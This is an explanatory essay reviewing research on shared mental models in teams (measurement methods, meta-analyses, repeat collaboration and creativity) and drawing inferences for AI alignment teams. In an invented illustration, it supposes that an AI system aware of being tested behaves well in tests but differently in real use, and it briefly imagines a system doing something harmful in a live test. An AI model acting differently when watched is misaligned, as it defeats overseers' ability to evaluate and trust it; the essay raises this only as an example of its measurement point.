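# Shared mental models in teams and their lessons for AI alignment research

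## What a shared mental model is and how it is measured

The members of a team have a shared mental model when they hold a similar, organized understanding of their task, their situation or the way they work together. Some papers call this a "team mental model". Organizational psychologists have studied since about 1990 whether teams with shared mental models do better, and they still disagree. Some think that similar understanding lets people coordinate. Others think that it narrows their thinking when a problem is new or unclear, or that a team gains more by dividing knowledge well than by sharing it.

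The disagreement bears on whether everyone on an alignment team should hold the same threat model. Alignment teams research how to make AI systems pursue intended goals and stay under human oversight. A threat model is an account of how an AI system could come to cause serious harm, and a team uses one or more of them to choose what to research. The evidence on shared mental models comes from soldiers, aircrews, students at flight simulators and other teams far from AI research, so any implications for alignment teams are inferences.

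### Crews that coordinate with little talk

The idea of a shared mental model started from an observation that members of expert military teams coordinated seamlessly while saying very little to each other. In 1990, Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas, two psychologists who worked on team training for the US Navy, proposed that the members shared an understanding of the key elements of their situation. This let them anticipate each other's needs, interpret incoming information in compatible ways, and make decisions together (summarized by Resick, Murase and colleagues in *Mental Model Metrics and Team Adaptability*).

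Cannon-Bowers and Salas borrowed the term "mental model" from cognitive psychology, where it means the organized knowledge a person uses to describe a system, explain what it is doing and predict what it will do next. Someone with a good mental model of a car can say why it will not start. Lim and Klein (2006) point out in *Team mental models and team performance* that a mental model is only a person's perception of reality. It can be inaccurate or incoherent, even when a whole team shares it.

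*Teamwork in multi-person systems* (Paris, Salas and Cannon-Bowers, 2000) reports that the first serious studies of team processes, in the 1950s and 1960s, dealt largely with military teams under time pressure. Much of the later interest followed visible failures such as aircraft accidents. The paper calls the shared mental model the "hallmark of the nineties" in team research.

One of those early studies, by Hemphill and Rush in 1952, looks like a forerunner. They gave the members of B-29 bomber crews a multiple-choice exam on the duties of seven fellow crew members. Those who scored higher were also rated more effective as crews. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, count this as indirect support. It is indirect because the exam showed that people in good crews knew each other's jobs, but nobody compared members'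 pictures of the work to check whether they shared one.

A shared mental model is thought to help teammates coordinate because common knowledge lets them form accurate expectations of what the others will do and need. They can then fit their own actions to those expectations without stopping to discuss strategy. This should matter most when a team has to adapt fast. *Transforming Teams of Experts into Expert Teams* (Bisbey, Traylor and Salas, 2021) gives the example of a surgical team. Nurses and physicians are each expert in their own role, and with a shared mental model they can also anticipate each other's needs and know whom to look to when a problem comes up.

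Even the founders of the idea never proposed that every team member should know everything. Stout and her co-authors describe a fighter aircraft with a pilot and a flight officer who runs the radar. The pilot probably doesn't need to understand in detail how the radar works, but he should understand when the radar scope is failing to show crucial flight information, so that he can supply it himself. The researchers admitted that it was hard to say without experiments which parts of the knowledge must overlap, and they relied on intuition.

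### What members share, and how to grade it

In 1993 Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Sharolyn Converse split the content of shared mental models into four kinds. Later researchers merged these into two that are easier to work with: a task model, which concerns the work, and a team model, which concerns the people.

| Kind of content (1993) | What it covers | Merged into |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | The technology and tools the team works with | Task model |
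| Task | Procedures, strategies, contingencies, conditions in the environment | Task model |
| Team interaction | Responsibilities, norms, who deals with whom | Team model |
| Teammates | Each other's knowledge, skills, attitudes, strengths and weaknesses | Team model |

By analogy, an alignment team's task model would include its threat model and its members' views on which experiments are informative. Knowing which colleague understands the training code would be part of the team model.

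The merger of the original four kinds of mental model into two, task models and team models, goes back to Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000). In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, they measured the two separately in 56 pairs of students flying simulated combat missions. Most later work kept the division. In *The Five-Factor Perceived Shared Mental Model Scale*, van Rensburg, Santos and colleagues (2022) see little reason to group how members should communicate with where expertise sits in the team. They return to the original four kinds and add a fifth that other researchers had since proposed, a shared understanding of time. Task and team models do seem at least partly distinct in practice. Across the 71 infantry teams that Lim and Klein studied, teams whose members had similar task models also tended to have similar team models, but the correlation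 was 0.55, so many teams were alike on one and less so on the other.

Researchers rate team members' mental models on similarity, which is how closely the models match each other, and accuracy (some papers say "quality"), which is how closely they match a reference standard, usually an expert's model. Lim and Klein point out that members whose models are similar but inaccurate can have little conflict, agree on their priorities, and coordinate well while pursuing the wrong ones.

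Similarity and accuracy overlap because members who all match the expert almost perfectly must also match each other. The reverse is not true, since a whole team can agree on something false. In the infantry teams, similarity and accuracy correlated at 0.57 for task models and 0.53 for team models. If a researcher measures only similarity, its apparent benefit will therefore include some of the benefit of accuracy.

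Transactive memory, unlike a shared mental model, divides knowledge among team members, each of whom knows who holds the other parts. Members mainly need to share this knowledge of who knows what. The term "team cognition" covers both shared mental models and transactive memory. Both ideas apply to teams with some interdependence, meaning that one member's work depends on what other members do.

### From ratings to a number

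Researchers can't observe a mental model directly, so they have to elicit it in a form they can compare with another person's. Lim and Klein print their whole instrument, so their study is a good example to work through.

To choose the concepts, Lim and Klein asked five people with long experience of training and evaluating this type of combat team what makes such a team effective. They used the answers to write 14 statements about the task, such as "Team members are proficient with their own weapons", and 14 about the team, such as "Team members trust each other". Both lists include "The team is highly effective", so that the ratings would also show what each soldier thought effectiveness depended on.

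Each soldier then rated every possible pair of statements within a list from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (highly related). Fourteen statements make 14 × 13 / 2 = 91 pairs, so the two lists required 182 ratings per person. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of concepts, so thirty concepts would require 435 ratings.

A program called Pathfinder then turned each soldier's ratings into a network. The statements are the nodes, and closely related statements are a short distance apart. To strip noise from the ratings and leave the essential links, Pathfinder keeps a direct link between two nodes only if no indirect path is shorter. In Lim and Klein's illustration, A and B are 1 apart, B and C are 3 apart, and A and C are 5 apart. The path from A to C through B is only 4 long, so Pathfinder removes the direct link between A and C.

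The comparison comes last. For two members' networks,

similarity = X / (T − X)

where X is the number of links that appear in both networks and T is the number of links in the first plus the number in the second. Suppose one network has four links and the other has three of the same four. Then X is 3, T is 7, and the similarity is 3 / (7 − 3) = 0.75. A score of 0 means no common links and 1 means identical networks. Lim and Klein did this for every pair of soldiers in a team and averaged the results, which gave the team's similarity. For accuracy they compared each soldier with a reference network instead, built by averaging the ratings of three army captains, and again took the mean over the team.

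After ten weeks together, the average team had a similarity of only 0.20 on both the task model and the team model, so two soldiers in the same section typically had about a fifth of their links in common. The three captains agreed with each other far more, at 0.71 on the task model and 0.59 on the team model. "Shared" in this literature is therefore a matter of degree, and can describe models with only modest overlap.

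An average can also hide differences within a team. In one team of eight whose scores Lim and Klein report, the closest pair scored 0.53, the most distant pair scored 0.08, and one soldier scored no higher than 0.24 with anyone. A team of seven like-minded people and one outlier can have the same average as a team in which everyone differs a little. Anyone who values dissent would want to tell those two teams apart.

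Other researchers skip the network and correlate two members' ratings directly. The correlation is 1 when the two sets of ratings rise and fall exactly in step, 0 when there is no such pattern, and −1 when one set rises exactly as the other falls. Papers often call it a "QAP correlation", after a procedure for testing significance when observations depend on each other, but according to *Evaluating shared mental model measures*, its value is the same as an ordinary Pearson correlation. Lim and Klein scored 74 pairs of soldiers both with the network and by direct correlation, and the two sets of scores correlated at about 0.88, so the choice of formula matters little here.

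The choice of concepts may matter more. Because the researchers supply the list, a soldier who thinks something else decides the outcome cannot record that view. "Related" is also vague, so two people can both rate a pair 7 while one thinks the first thing causes the second and the other thinks the reverse. Lim and Klein name both problems. These limitations would probably be more serious for an alignment team than for an infantry section, because an alignment team may well disagree about what belongs on the list and about what causes what. This is a guess by analogy, since the soldiers' list came from people who had watched many infantry teams succeed and fail.

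### Maps, card sorts and surveys

Paired ratings are the most common method, but there are several others. In a card sort, members group cards describing critical incidents into piles that make sense to them. In a concept map, they arrange given concepts in order, often as the sequence of steps in a mission, and the researcher counts the links that two members have in common. Two members who both put "avoid enemy fire" directly before "destroy your target" share one link, wherever it falls in the sequence, but they don't share it if one of them reverses the order. A causal map resembles paired ratings, except that members say whether one thing increases or decreases another, and by how much. In cognitive mapping, researchers pick out concepts from what members have said or written and draw the connections themselves, rather than giving members a list. This lets members choose the content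 but requires a lot of coding.

To measure perceived agreement, researchers ask members how far they agree with a series of statements, some of which amount to "we understand this in the same way", and average the answers. Van Rensburg and colleagues developed a 20-item scale that takes a few minutes to complete. It needs no analysis of the particular task, so the same questions fit a surgical team and a sales team. They defend the approach by arguing that a team can hardly use its agreement if it does not know it agrees. They also concede its main weakness, that members can believe they agree when they do not. This kind of survey also does not show how any member's knowledge is organized. Perceived and actual similarity seem to be associated with different outcomes, too. Van Rensburg and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Marhefka and others in which perceived similarity was associated with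 greater team viability, and actual similarity with better performance.

An alignment team would be running an informal version of this survey if its members asked each other in a meeting whether they all had the same understanding.

### How far the method decides the result

*Evaluating shared mental model measures* tested whether teams that score high on one of these methods also score high on the others, as they should if all the methods measure the same thing. In the experiment, 96 pairs of students learned a flight-combat game, and every student made a concept map, a set of paired ratings and a causal map from the same eight concepts. The scores hardly agreed. Paired ratings and causal maps had a correlation of 0.26 in the expected direction, and the concept maps had no significant relation to either. The researchers also matched each student with every student except the actual partner,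 and the correlations across the resulting 18,240 artificial pairs were weaker still.

They then swapped the formulas, scoring the causal maps with a correlation and the paired ratings with the formula normally used for causal maps. Scores agreed much better when they came from the same ratings under different formulas than when they came from different ratings under the same formula. So the disagreement comes mostly from what researchers ask people to judge. Answering "how related are these?" plausibly draws on knowledge of facts, and answering "in what order do these happen?" on knowledge of procedure, and two people can match on one and differ on the other. The students had only just learned the game, though, and more settled teams might give more consistent scores.

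Resick and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2010 with 56 four-person teams who governed a simulated city. Members rated how related ten key decisions were, ranked the same ten by priority, and rated the importance of each on its own. Similarity scores from the networks of relatedness ratings correlated at 0.42 with those from the rankings and at 0.23 with those from the importance ratings. Scores from the rankings and the importance ratings correlated at 0.02. Only the network scores helped predict how well the teams performed.

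The widest check on measurement is *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* by Dechurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), a meta-analysis, which statistically pools earlier studies. They screened 225 studies and kept 23, covering 1,511 teams. All 23 compared members with each other, not only with an expert, and studies of transactive memory were excluded. The meta-analysis covered two outcomes, performance and team process, which is what members do together on the way to a result, such as planning, coordinating and backing each other up. The table gives the average correlations between similarity and these outcomes, corrected for unreliable measurement, with the number of results behind each in brackets.

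| How researchers drew out the models | Correlation with process | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Paired ratings | 0.27 (6) | 0.23 (9) |
| Concept maps or card sorts | 0.17 (3) | 0.31 (6) |
| Questionnaires | −0.05 (5) | 0.39 (6) |

Teams whose members had more similar mental models performed better, whichever method was used to measure similarity. Similarity was also associated with team process when measured with paired ratings, but not with questionnaires. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus conclude that how members organize their knowledge predicts how they work together, while measuring what they know is enough to predict performance. Questionnaires do not record how knowledge is organized, so they do not detect the link with process.

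This may be right, but there is little data behind it. The five questionnaire results on process vary so much that the estimated range for the true correlation runs from −0.52 to 0.43, so the average of −0.05 is a poor guide to any one of them. The evidence for a difference between 0.27 and 0.17 is also weaker than it looks. Dechurch and Mesmer-Magnus treat the difference as real because the two confidence intervals do not overlap. But they print the first interval as 0.27 to 0.27, and six studies covering 271 teams cannot estimate a correlation that precisely. The ordinary standard error for a sample of that size is about 0.06, and the second sample is smaller. They do warn readers against fine comparisons between methods until more studies exist. The broader contrast between methods that capture the organization of knowledge and methods that do not still holds, but it too rests on a handful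 of studies.

If a survey finds no link between shared mental models and coordination but a study using paired ratings does, the two results do not contradict each other, because the studies may have measured different things.

### Two researchers who agree and are wrong

An invented example shows how similarity and accuracy can diverge completely. Two members of an alignment team rate the six pairs formed by four concepts: high reward in training, good behaviour in tests, good behaviour in real use, and the AI system's awareness that it is being tested. The last column gives a reference model, which is assumed to be correct.

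| Pair of concepts | Researcher A | Researcher B | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in tests – behaviour in use | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Reward in training – behaviour in use | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Awareness of testing – behaviour in tests | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Awareness of testing – behaviour in use | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Reward in training – behaviour in tests | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Reward in training – awareness of testing | 3 | 3 | 5 |

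In the reference model, a system's awareness that it is being tested matters a great deal, and test results are a poor guide to how it will perform in use. Both researchers think instead that this awareness hardly matters and that a system that does well in tests will do well in use.

Each column averages 4. Subtracting 4 from A's ratings gives 3, 2, −2, −3, 1, −1, and from B's 2, 3, −3, −2, 1, −1. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives 26. The correlation is this total divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. Each sum of squares is 28, so the divisor is also 28, and the correlation is 26 / 28, or about 0.93. The same steps give −27 / 28, or about −0.96, for both A and B against the reference. This team would score near the top on similarity and near the bottom on accuracy.

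The formula for causal maps gives the same pattern with a less extreme contrast. It adds up the absolute differences between two people's ratings and divides by the largest possible total, so 0 means identical ratings and 1 means the greatest possible difference. A and B differ by 4 points out of a possible 36, or 0.11. Each differs from the reference by 24 points, or 0.67.

A and B would find each other easy to work with. They would agree on which experiments to run and divide them up with little discussion. They could not see the problem from their own two columns, because the only sign of it is in the third column.

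In published studies, the third column comes from people with relevant expertise. Lim and Klein used captains with at least five years of service. Resick and colleagues used three members of their own research team who knew the game well, rated the decisions separately and then discussed their differences until they reached a consensus. In both cases, the experts' judgment could be checked against results in the task. Armies rehearse ambushes and grade them, and the simulated city's program determines which decisions make it grow.

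Alignment research often has no agreed reference for judging accuracy. Many threat models concern harms that have not happened yet, from systems that nobody has built, and experienced researchers hold different ones. An alignment team could measure its own similarity in an afternoon with the methods above, but it could not measure its accuracy on the questions where accuracy matters most. Lim and Klein describe a partial substitute from a 2005 study, in which Mathieu and colleagues compared teams with several experts whose models differed from one another, and used the term "quality" where others say "accuracy". An alignment team could similarly compare its ratings with those of several senior researchers who disagree. The team would learn whose view it had adopted, perhaps without noticing, but would still have to judge that view on other grounds.

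## The case that similar models help teams coordinate

Teammates with similar mental models can predict each other's actions when there is no time to talk. This can help a great deal even when the model they share is no better than an alternative.

Suppose a section of eight soldiers walks into an ambush and can break out to the left or to the right. Either direction works if everyone takes the same one. If each soldier picks at random, the chance that all eight go the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 128. Now suppose they have similar task models, so that each soldier has a 95% chance of going left. The chance that all eight go left is 0.95⁸, or about two in three. Left is no better than right, so the whole gain comes from similarity. A sergeant with time to shout "left" could do as well, so similar models should matter most when a team cannot talk.

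Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021), in *Conditioning team cognition*, call this implicit coordination. In explicit coordination, members talk or make a plan.

Someone who can predict what a teammate will need can provide it without being asked, like the fighter pilot who steps in when the radar scope fails. Members who rank their priorities the same way do not have to negotiate over what to do first. Stout and colleagues add that shared mental models help a team keep track of what is going on around it in fast-changing tasks.

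By inference, this argument would apply to an alignment team if several people had only minutes to stop an AI system that began doing something harmful in a live test. The argument is much weaker when the team is choosing its experiments for the next three months, because its members have time to talk.

### Fifty-six pairs in a flight simulator

The best-known test of this idea is *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, a 2000 study by Mathieu and colleagues. Fifty-six pairs of undergraduates flew missions in a flight-combat simulation on a personal computer. Working alone, each student rated pairs of concepts, and a network program compared the partners' ratings, much as in Lim and Klein's later study. This gave each pair of students one similarity score for their task models and another for their team models. The researchers examined how these scores related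 to team process (coordination, cooperation and communication) and to performance, which included the number of targets the partners eliminated.

Partners with more similar task models worked together better and performed better, and so did partners with more similar team models. Team process, or how well partners worked together, "fully mediated" the link between similarity and performance. Pairs with more similar models had better process, and pairs with better process performed better, but once process was accounted for, similarity did not further help predict performance. The theory predicts this pattern, since a shared mental model can improve a pair's score only by helping the two people coordinate.

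However, "fully" is a strong claim to make from a sample of 56. At that size, researchers can't distinguish a correlation from zero unless it reaches about 0.26, so they could easily have missed a modest direct effect.

Lim and Klein contrast this result with their own infantry study, which found a direct link between similarity and performance. They suggest their soldiers had to act under stress and intense time pressure, with little chance to talk. But they did not measure team process, so coordination may have mediated the link in their study too.

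Teams may also benefit more from good teamwork when their members have similar models. In *Shared mental models as moderators of team process-performance relationships*, teams planned a construction project in a simulation. Good team process improved performance in general, and improved it more in teams whose members had similar team models.

### Agreeing or being right

If a team with similar models does well, its members may simply all be right. Studies that measure both similarity and accuracy can try to separate the two, and Lim and Klein's study of 71 infantry sections is the most informative of those covered here. The army had assigned the soldiers to sections at random. Three weeks after they rated the concepts, each section spent a day on a circuit in the jungle, where its tasks included laying an ambush and evacuating casualties. Trained assessors rated how efficiently and how well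 it did each task. The ratings had these correlations with the sections' mental models:

| | Similarity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Task model | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Team model | 0.21 | 0.23 |

Similarity and accuracy overlap, so Lim and Klein entered both into the same regression. They also controlled for each section's battalion, because the three battalions had different trainers and assessors. For task models, similarity then appeared to matter more than accuracy, the reverse of the order without these adjustments. Among sections whose task models were equally accurate, those one standard deviation higher on similarity scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on performance. With similarity held constant, the figure for accuracy was 0.19. For team models, the figures were 0.18 for similarity, which just missed statistical significance, and 0.21 for accuracy.

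The reversal depends on the control for battalion. Without it, the published correlations across the whole sample imply a coefficient of nearly 0.4 for the accuracy of task models and less than 0.1 for their similarity. Similarity is the stronger predictor only when one compares sections within a battalion. That comparison is fairer because it does not mix the scores of different assessors. Still, a result that changes this much with one control is weak support for either side.

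Similarity should also help more when the shared model is accurate. Lim and Klein tested for this interaction and did not find it, though they note that such interactions are hard to detect. They report that Mathieu and others did find one in a 2005 laboratory study, where pairs performed best if they shared a high-quality team model. In that study, the similarity of task models predicted both process and performance, but neither the quality of models nor the similarity of team models predicted either on its own. In 2000, Marks and others found that teams with more accurate models performed better, while Webber and others found no significant relationship between accuracy and performance.

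### Three meta-analyses of largely the same studies

Single studies of fifty or seventy teams will often disagree by chance, so the pooled results deserve more weight. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) pooled 65 studies of team cognition as a whole, including transactive memory. Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues updated it in 2017 under the same title. The 2021 paper by Niler and colleagues then examined which kinds of team show the strongest link between team cognition and performance. The table gives the papers' overall correlations between the two, corrected for unreliable measurement.

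| Meta-analysis | Results pooled | Teams | Average correlation | 80% credibility interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010 | 60 | 3,512 | 0.38 | 0.17 to 0.59 |
| Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2017 | 107 | 7,775 | 0.35 | 0.16 to 0.55 |
| Niler and colleagues, 2021 | 107 | 7,778 | 0.35 | 0.16 to 0.54 |

The last two rows almost certainly describe the same data. They have the same number of results, and their totals differ by three teams. All five people who wrote the 2017 paper also worked on the 2021 paper, and both times they started from the 2010 collection and added newer studies. The 2021 average is therefore no independent confirmation of the 2017 one, and the 2010 studies are part of both. (The text of the 2017 paper mentions 128 studies and 4,943 teams. That number of teams cannot be squared with the 7,775 in its own table.)

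The newer studies are still a useful check on the older ones. If the update included the 2010 results unchanged, the 47 results added since then must average about 0.33, so the link held up in the new data and was only slightly weaker.

For shared mental models alone, the average correlation was 0.32 in 2010 and 0.39 in 2017, while the figure for transactive memory fell. The 2010 paper also separates similarity from accuracy. Similarity had an average correlation with performance of 0.30 across 28 results, and accuracy 0.34 across 15. The confidence intervals overlap almost entirely, so the pooled studies do not show that one matters more than the other.

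### What a correlation of 0.35 means

A correlation of 0.35 means that about 12% of the variation in performance (0.35 squared) is associated with variation in team cognition. The other 88% reflects everything else, such as skill, leadership, equipment and luck.

Suppose someone picks two teams at random and bets that the one with the higher score on team cognition will also perform better. With no correlation, they would win half the time. With a correlation of 0.35, they would win about 61% of the time, assuming that both scores follow a bell curve. That edge would be useful to someone who trains hundreds of crews, but it is little help in predicting how any one team will perform.

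The 0.35 correlation is also an estimate of what researchers would find with perfect measures. Random error in rating scales and performance scores weakens any correlation between them, and the meta-analyses correct for this. Before correction, the average correlation was 0.30, at which someone would win the bet 60% of the time.

The 80% credibility interval of 0.16 to 0.55 means that the true correlation lies in this range in about 80% of settings, below it in 10% and above it in 10%. The bet would win 55% of the time at the bottom of the range and 69% at the top. The confidence interval for the 2017 average, 0.31 to 0.39, describes the uncertainty about the average itself. Researchers therefore know the average fairly well, but know much less about what to expect in a new kind of team. Random error and unreliable measures explain only about 42% of the variation between the results, so most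 of it probably reflects real differences between teams, tasks and methods.

### Does coordination explain the link?

The pooled results can also be used to test whether similarity improves performance only by improving team process, as in the flight simulator. If so, the correlation between similarity and performance should equal the correlation between similarity and process multiplied by the correlation between process and performance. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus report 0.33 for similarity and process, and take 0.29 for process and performance from an earlier meta-analysis. The product is about 0.10, only a third of the 0.30 they found between similarity and performance. In their narrower meta-analysis, they found a lower correlation between similarity and process, 0.22 with a credibility interval of −0.06 to 0.50, which would widen the gap.

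Their regression also supports this. Team process and cohesion (how attached members are to the team) together explained 11.6% of the differences in performance, and adding team cognition raised this to 18.4%. In the 2017 update, the increase was from 11.7% to 16.7%. Cognition should have added nothing if it worked only through the kinds of process researchers had measured.

The extra link between similarity and performance could come from silent coordination, which would fit the theory. Silent coordination is harder to record than explicit process, such as planning and communicating, which researchers can see and hear. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus say that most research has concentrated on explicit process, and call for studies that measure implicit coordination too. Until those studies exist, the link could also come from something else that raises both similarity and performance, such as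 able members who learn the task quickly.

The theory also predicts that similar and accurate models should help action teams most, because these teams, such as combat and surgical teams, have to synchronize what they do under time pressure. As DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus predicted, the correlation with process was higher in action teams (0.33) than in decision-making teams (0.15). Contrary to their prediction, the correlation with performance was lower in action teams (0.25) than in decision-making teams (0.40). The highest correlation with performance, 0.52, was in project teams, a category that includes research groups, but it comes from only three studies with 100 teams in total, and its confidence interval runs from 0.23 to 0.81. Similar and accurate models also had a stronger link with process in highly interdependent teams than in moderately interdependent ones, but a weaker link with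 performance.

These comparisons may reflect differences in method as much as differences between teams. The correlation between shared mental models and performance was 0.26 when researchers measured performance objectively, such as with a simulation score, and 0.42 when someone rated it. Raters may score a team higher because its members seem to agree. If studies of decision-making teams rely more on ratings, that alone could raise the correlation for those teams. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus had too few studies to examine team type and performance measure together.

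Niler and colleagues tested the related idea that team cognition matters most when a team has few other ways to coordinate. For example, a clear leader can settle who does what, so the team should depend less on its members' understanding. The table shows the comparisons in which they found a difference, with the number of results in brackets. These figures cover both shared mental models and transactive memory, combined.

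| Feature of the team | Weaker link with performance | Stronger link with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, age and similar traits | Members alike: 0.32 (12) | Members mixed: 0.42 (8) |
| Reliance on people outside the team | Low: 0.32 (66) | High: 0.41 (17) |
| Authority | Clear leader: 0.28 (13) | Mostly self-managing: 0.35 (74) |
| Working times | Different: 0.22 (6) | The same: 0.36 (70) |
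| Place of work | Together, but communicating by computer: 0.23 (10) | Together: 0.35 (62) |

Neither the mix of expertise on a team nor the time members had worked together clearly mattered. Even the lowest and highest values in the table, 0.22 and 0.42, are not far apart in practice. The bet on the team with more team cognition would win 57% of the time at 0.22 and 64% at 0.42.

When Niler and colleagues controlled for the form of team cognition and how researchers had measured it, only the differences for working times and place of work clearly remained. Both fit poorly with the theory. The link was weaker for people who work apart, and the three studies of fully dispersed teams averaged 0.27. Niler and colleagues had predicted a stronger link for these people, because they find it harder to talk and so should depend more on implicit coordination. Their abstract is easy to misread as saying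 that the link was stronger.

They offer two explanations. Chat logs and shared documents may keep a dispersed team aligned, so it needs similar models less. Or teams that work in the same room may more often do urgent work, in which similar models matter more. The second explanation fits badly with the 2010 finding that the link between similar models and performance was weakest in action teams. If the first is right, an alignment team that keeps its plans and results in shared documents might gain less from similar models than the average of 0.35 suggests. That inference rests on a handful of studies, none of them about AI research.

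### Causes, students and new tasks

A correlation between similar mental models and team performance does not show that making members' models more similar would improve performance. Success may itself lead members to agree. Able or well-trained members may also learn the right model quickly, which makes their models similar, and perform well for other reasons. Niler and colleagues leave the direction of causation open and point out that some of their studies measured team cognition and performance at the same time.

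Lim and Klein did better on this point. They measured the soldiers' mental models three weeks before the assessment, so the assessment could not have influenced the ratings, although earlier successes in training could have. The army had also formed the sections at random, which makes large differences in ability between them less likely, but with seven or eight soldiers in each, some differences will remain.

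DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found nearly the same correlation between shared mental models and performance in experiments (0.31) as in other studies (0.32). But the experiments don't necessarily show that similar models improve performance, because a study can be an experiment without changing similarity itself. If researchers train some teams differently, and those teams end up with more similar models and better scores, the training may have improved the scores in some other way.

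Many of the teams were also small groups of students who met for a few hours to play a simulation. Of the 66 results for which Niler and colleagues could tell how long the team had existed, 30 came from teams that were together for less than a day and nine from teams that had lasted a year or more. This seems to make little difference to the average. The correlation was 0.31 for the teams that lasted hours and 0.30 for those that lasted years, and in the 2010 data, shared mental models correlated with performance at 0.32 both in the laboratory and in the field.

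Unpublished studies could have lowered the average, since researchers are more likely to publish a link than the absence of one. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus calculated that it would take 396 missing studies with no effect to lower the average from 0.38 to 0.05. That many are unlikely to exist, so the link is probably real, but a much smaller number could have lowered the average to 0.30 or 0.25.

For alignment research, the most important gap is that none of the three meta-analyses recorded how new the task was to the team. They recorded factors such as the type of team, its interdependence, the content of the mental models, and whether members worked in the same place. The closest measure was how long members had worked together, but a crew that has worked together for ten years can still meet a new problem. The average of 0.35 therefore mixes familiar and unfamiliar tasks in unknown proportions.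 Researchers have to change the task to find out whether similar models still help when the problem is new.

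## The case that similar models narrow a team's ideas

In the ambush, all eight soldiers had to choose the same direction, but a team looking for a new idea needs only one member to find it, so similarity becomes a handicap. Suppose five researchers each have a 20% chance of thinking of the right explanation for a puzzling result. If they think independently, the chance that at least one of them thinks of it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If all five think exactly alike, they succeed or fail together, and the chance is only 20%. If they split into two independent groups whose members think alike, it is 36%.

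This assumes that the others recognize the right explanation when they hear it, which requires some common understanding. The worry about shared mental models is that people who have worked together for a long time have plenty of common understanding but too few different ideas.

### How an old model gets in the way

Management researchers use the term "creative abrasion" for the useful friction between people who think differently. Skilton and Dooley (2010), in *The Effects of Repeat Collaboration on Creative Abrasion*, divide it into three processes: members generate ideas, disclose and argue for them, and converge on one. Skilton and Dooley propose that mental models from a team's earlier projects interfere with all three processes and so make the outcome less creative.

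*The Performance Implications of Shared Experience Across Creative Project Teams* (Skilton, 2006), a forerunner of this theory, illustrates these steps with software developers who are used to making products for a mass market and now have to modify one for a single customer. Under their old task model, a good feature is one that most users want, so they mostly think of features like that. One developer may suspect that this customer needs something unusual, but she doesn't bring it up because she can predict what each colleague would say. The familiar option also needs the least explaining when the team has to choose.

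Skilton argues that knowing exactly who knows what can lead team members to anticipate each other's responses instead of asking for them. This saves time in a cockpit, but on a new kind of project it can remove conversations in which someone would have learned something. Skilton expects that developers on such a project could talk more than ever but spend the time on disputes and blame.

Skilton and Dooley object only to mental models carried over from earlier work. Their argument does not apply to a new team that quickly reaches a similar understanding of a new problem. This suggests that an alignment team's ideas would be most at risk of narrowing if its members had formed their threat model while studying one kind of AI system and then moved on to a very different kind.

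The 2010 paper is theoretical and contains no new data. Readers can easily mistake it for empirical evidence because later writers cite it alongside studies that do have data. For instance, Twyman and Contractor (2019) list it in *Team Assembly* among their sources for the statement that performance suffers with repeated collaboration.

Skilton and Dooley propose two kinds of remedy. A team can write charters at the start of a project, so that members decide again how they will work and what this project is for. It can also bring in an outsider, who does not have the old model. In an earlier paper, Skilton points out that creative industries already do something like this. Pairs and trios often stay together in film, theatre and science, but whole teams rarely do, and science has a steady supply of newcomers in its graduate students and postdocs. Breaking up a team may also reduce efficiency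 less than expected. Skilton describes a 2003 experiment by Harrison and others in which teams of strangers who stayed together soon worked as efficiently as teams of people who already knew each other.

### Scientists, film crews and Broadway

Most of the evidence comes from archival records of who worked with whom. Skilton looked at articles in the most cited natural-science journals and found that multidisciplinary teams whose members had worked together more often produced articles with less scholarly impact. Shared experience made no significant difference in single-discipline teams.

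Leadership seemed to matter too. Articles had the most impact when a multidisciplinary team had a strong leader and little shared experience, and the least when such a team had a strong leader and a lot of shared experience. Skilton suspects that the leader helps the old habits persist.

His second study covered the people behind the camera in Hollywood films. Specialists who worked together repeatedly earned less, and their films got less marketing and did worse at the box office than expected for an equally competent team with no shared past. The pattern depended on the quality of the team, which Skilton calls the "Allen-Eastwood effect" after Woody Allen and Clint Eastwood, who keep working with the same high-quality crews. The 2006 paper summarizes both studies without sample sizes or effect sizes, so readers can see the direction of the results but can't judge their size or reliability.

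A later study, *Does the human capital of teams of natural science authors predict citation* (Skilton, 2009), supports the related point that different backgrounds help. In a random sample of articles from top journals, those written by teams with diverse disciplinary backgrounds received more citations.

Skilton also cites two studies of collaboration networks as support, but neither shows quite what he reports. Uzzi and Spiro (2005), in *Collaboration and Creativity*, examined 474 Broadway musicals from 1945 to 1989 and the 2,092 people who created them. Skilton says they found a strong negative relationship between shared experience and artistic success. But in their published tables, the share of a team's pairs who had worked together before had no significant relationship with profits or reviews, and the estimate for reviews was positive. Teams made up entirely of repeated pairs were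 estimated to score about 0.64 points higher than teams with none on a critics' scale from −2 to 2 (95% confidence interval roughly −0.13 to 1.40). The strongly negative coefficient in the same table is for another variable, the number of different people members had previously worked with.

This is weak evidence that reunions are harmless, because few Broadway teams consisted mostly of old partners. In the average team, only about 10% of the possible pairs had worked together before.

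Uzzi and Spiro are better known for an inverted U, in which success first rises with cohesion and then falls. But it describes the whole industry in a given year, not any one team. They measured how far collaborators of the same person tend to have worked with each other, and how many steps separate two artists on average, and compared both with a random network:

Q = (actual clustering / random clustering) / (actual path length / random path length)

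In 1945, clustering was 3.7 times the random level and path length was 1.4 times the random level, so Q, the ratio of the two, was about 2.6. When Q is high, people who know each other well, or know the same third parties, link many of the shows. A musical was about 2.5 times as likely to be a hit at a Q of about 2.6 as at the lowest Q, about 1.4, but the chance fell again above 2.6.

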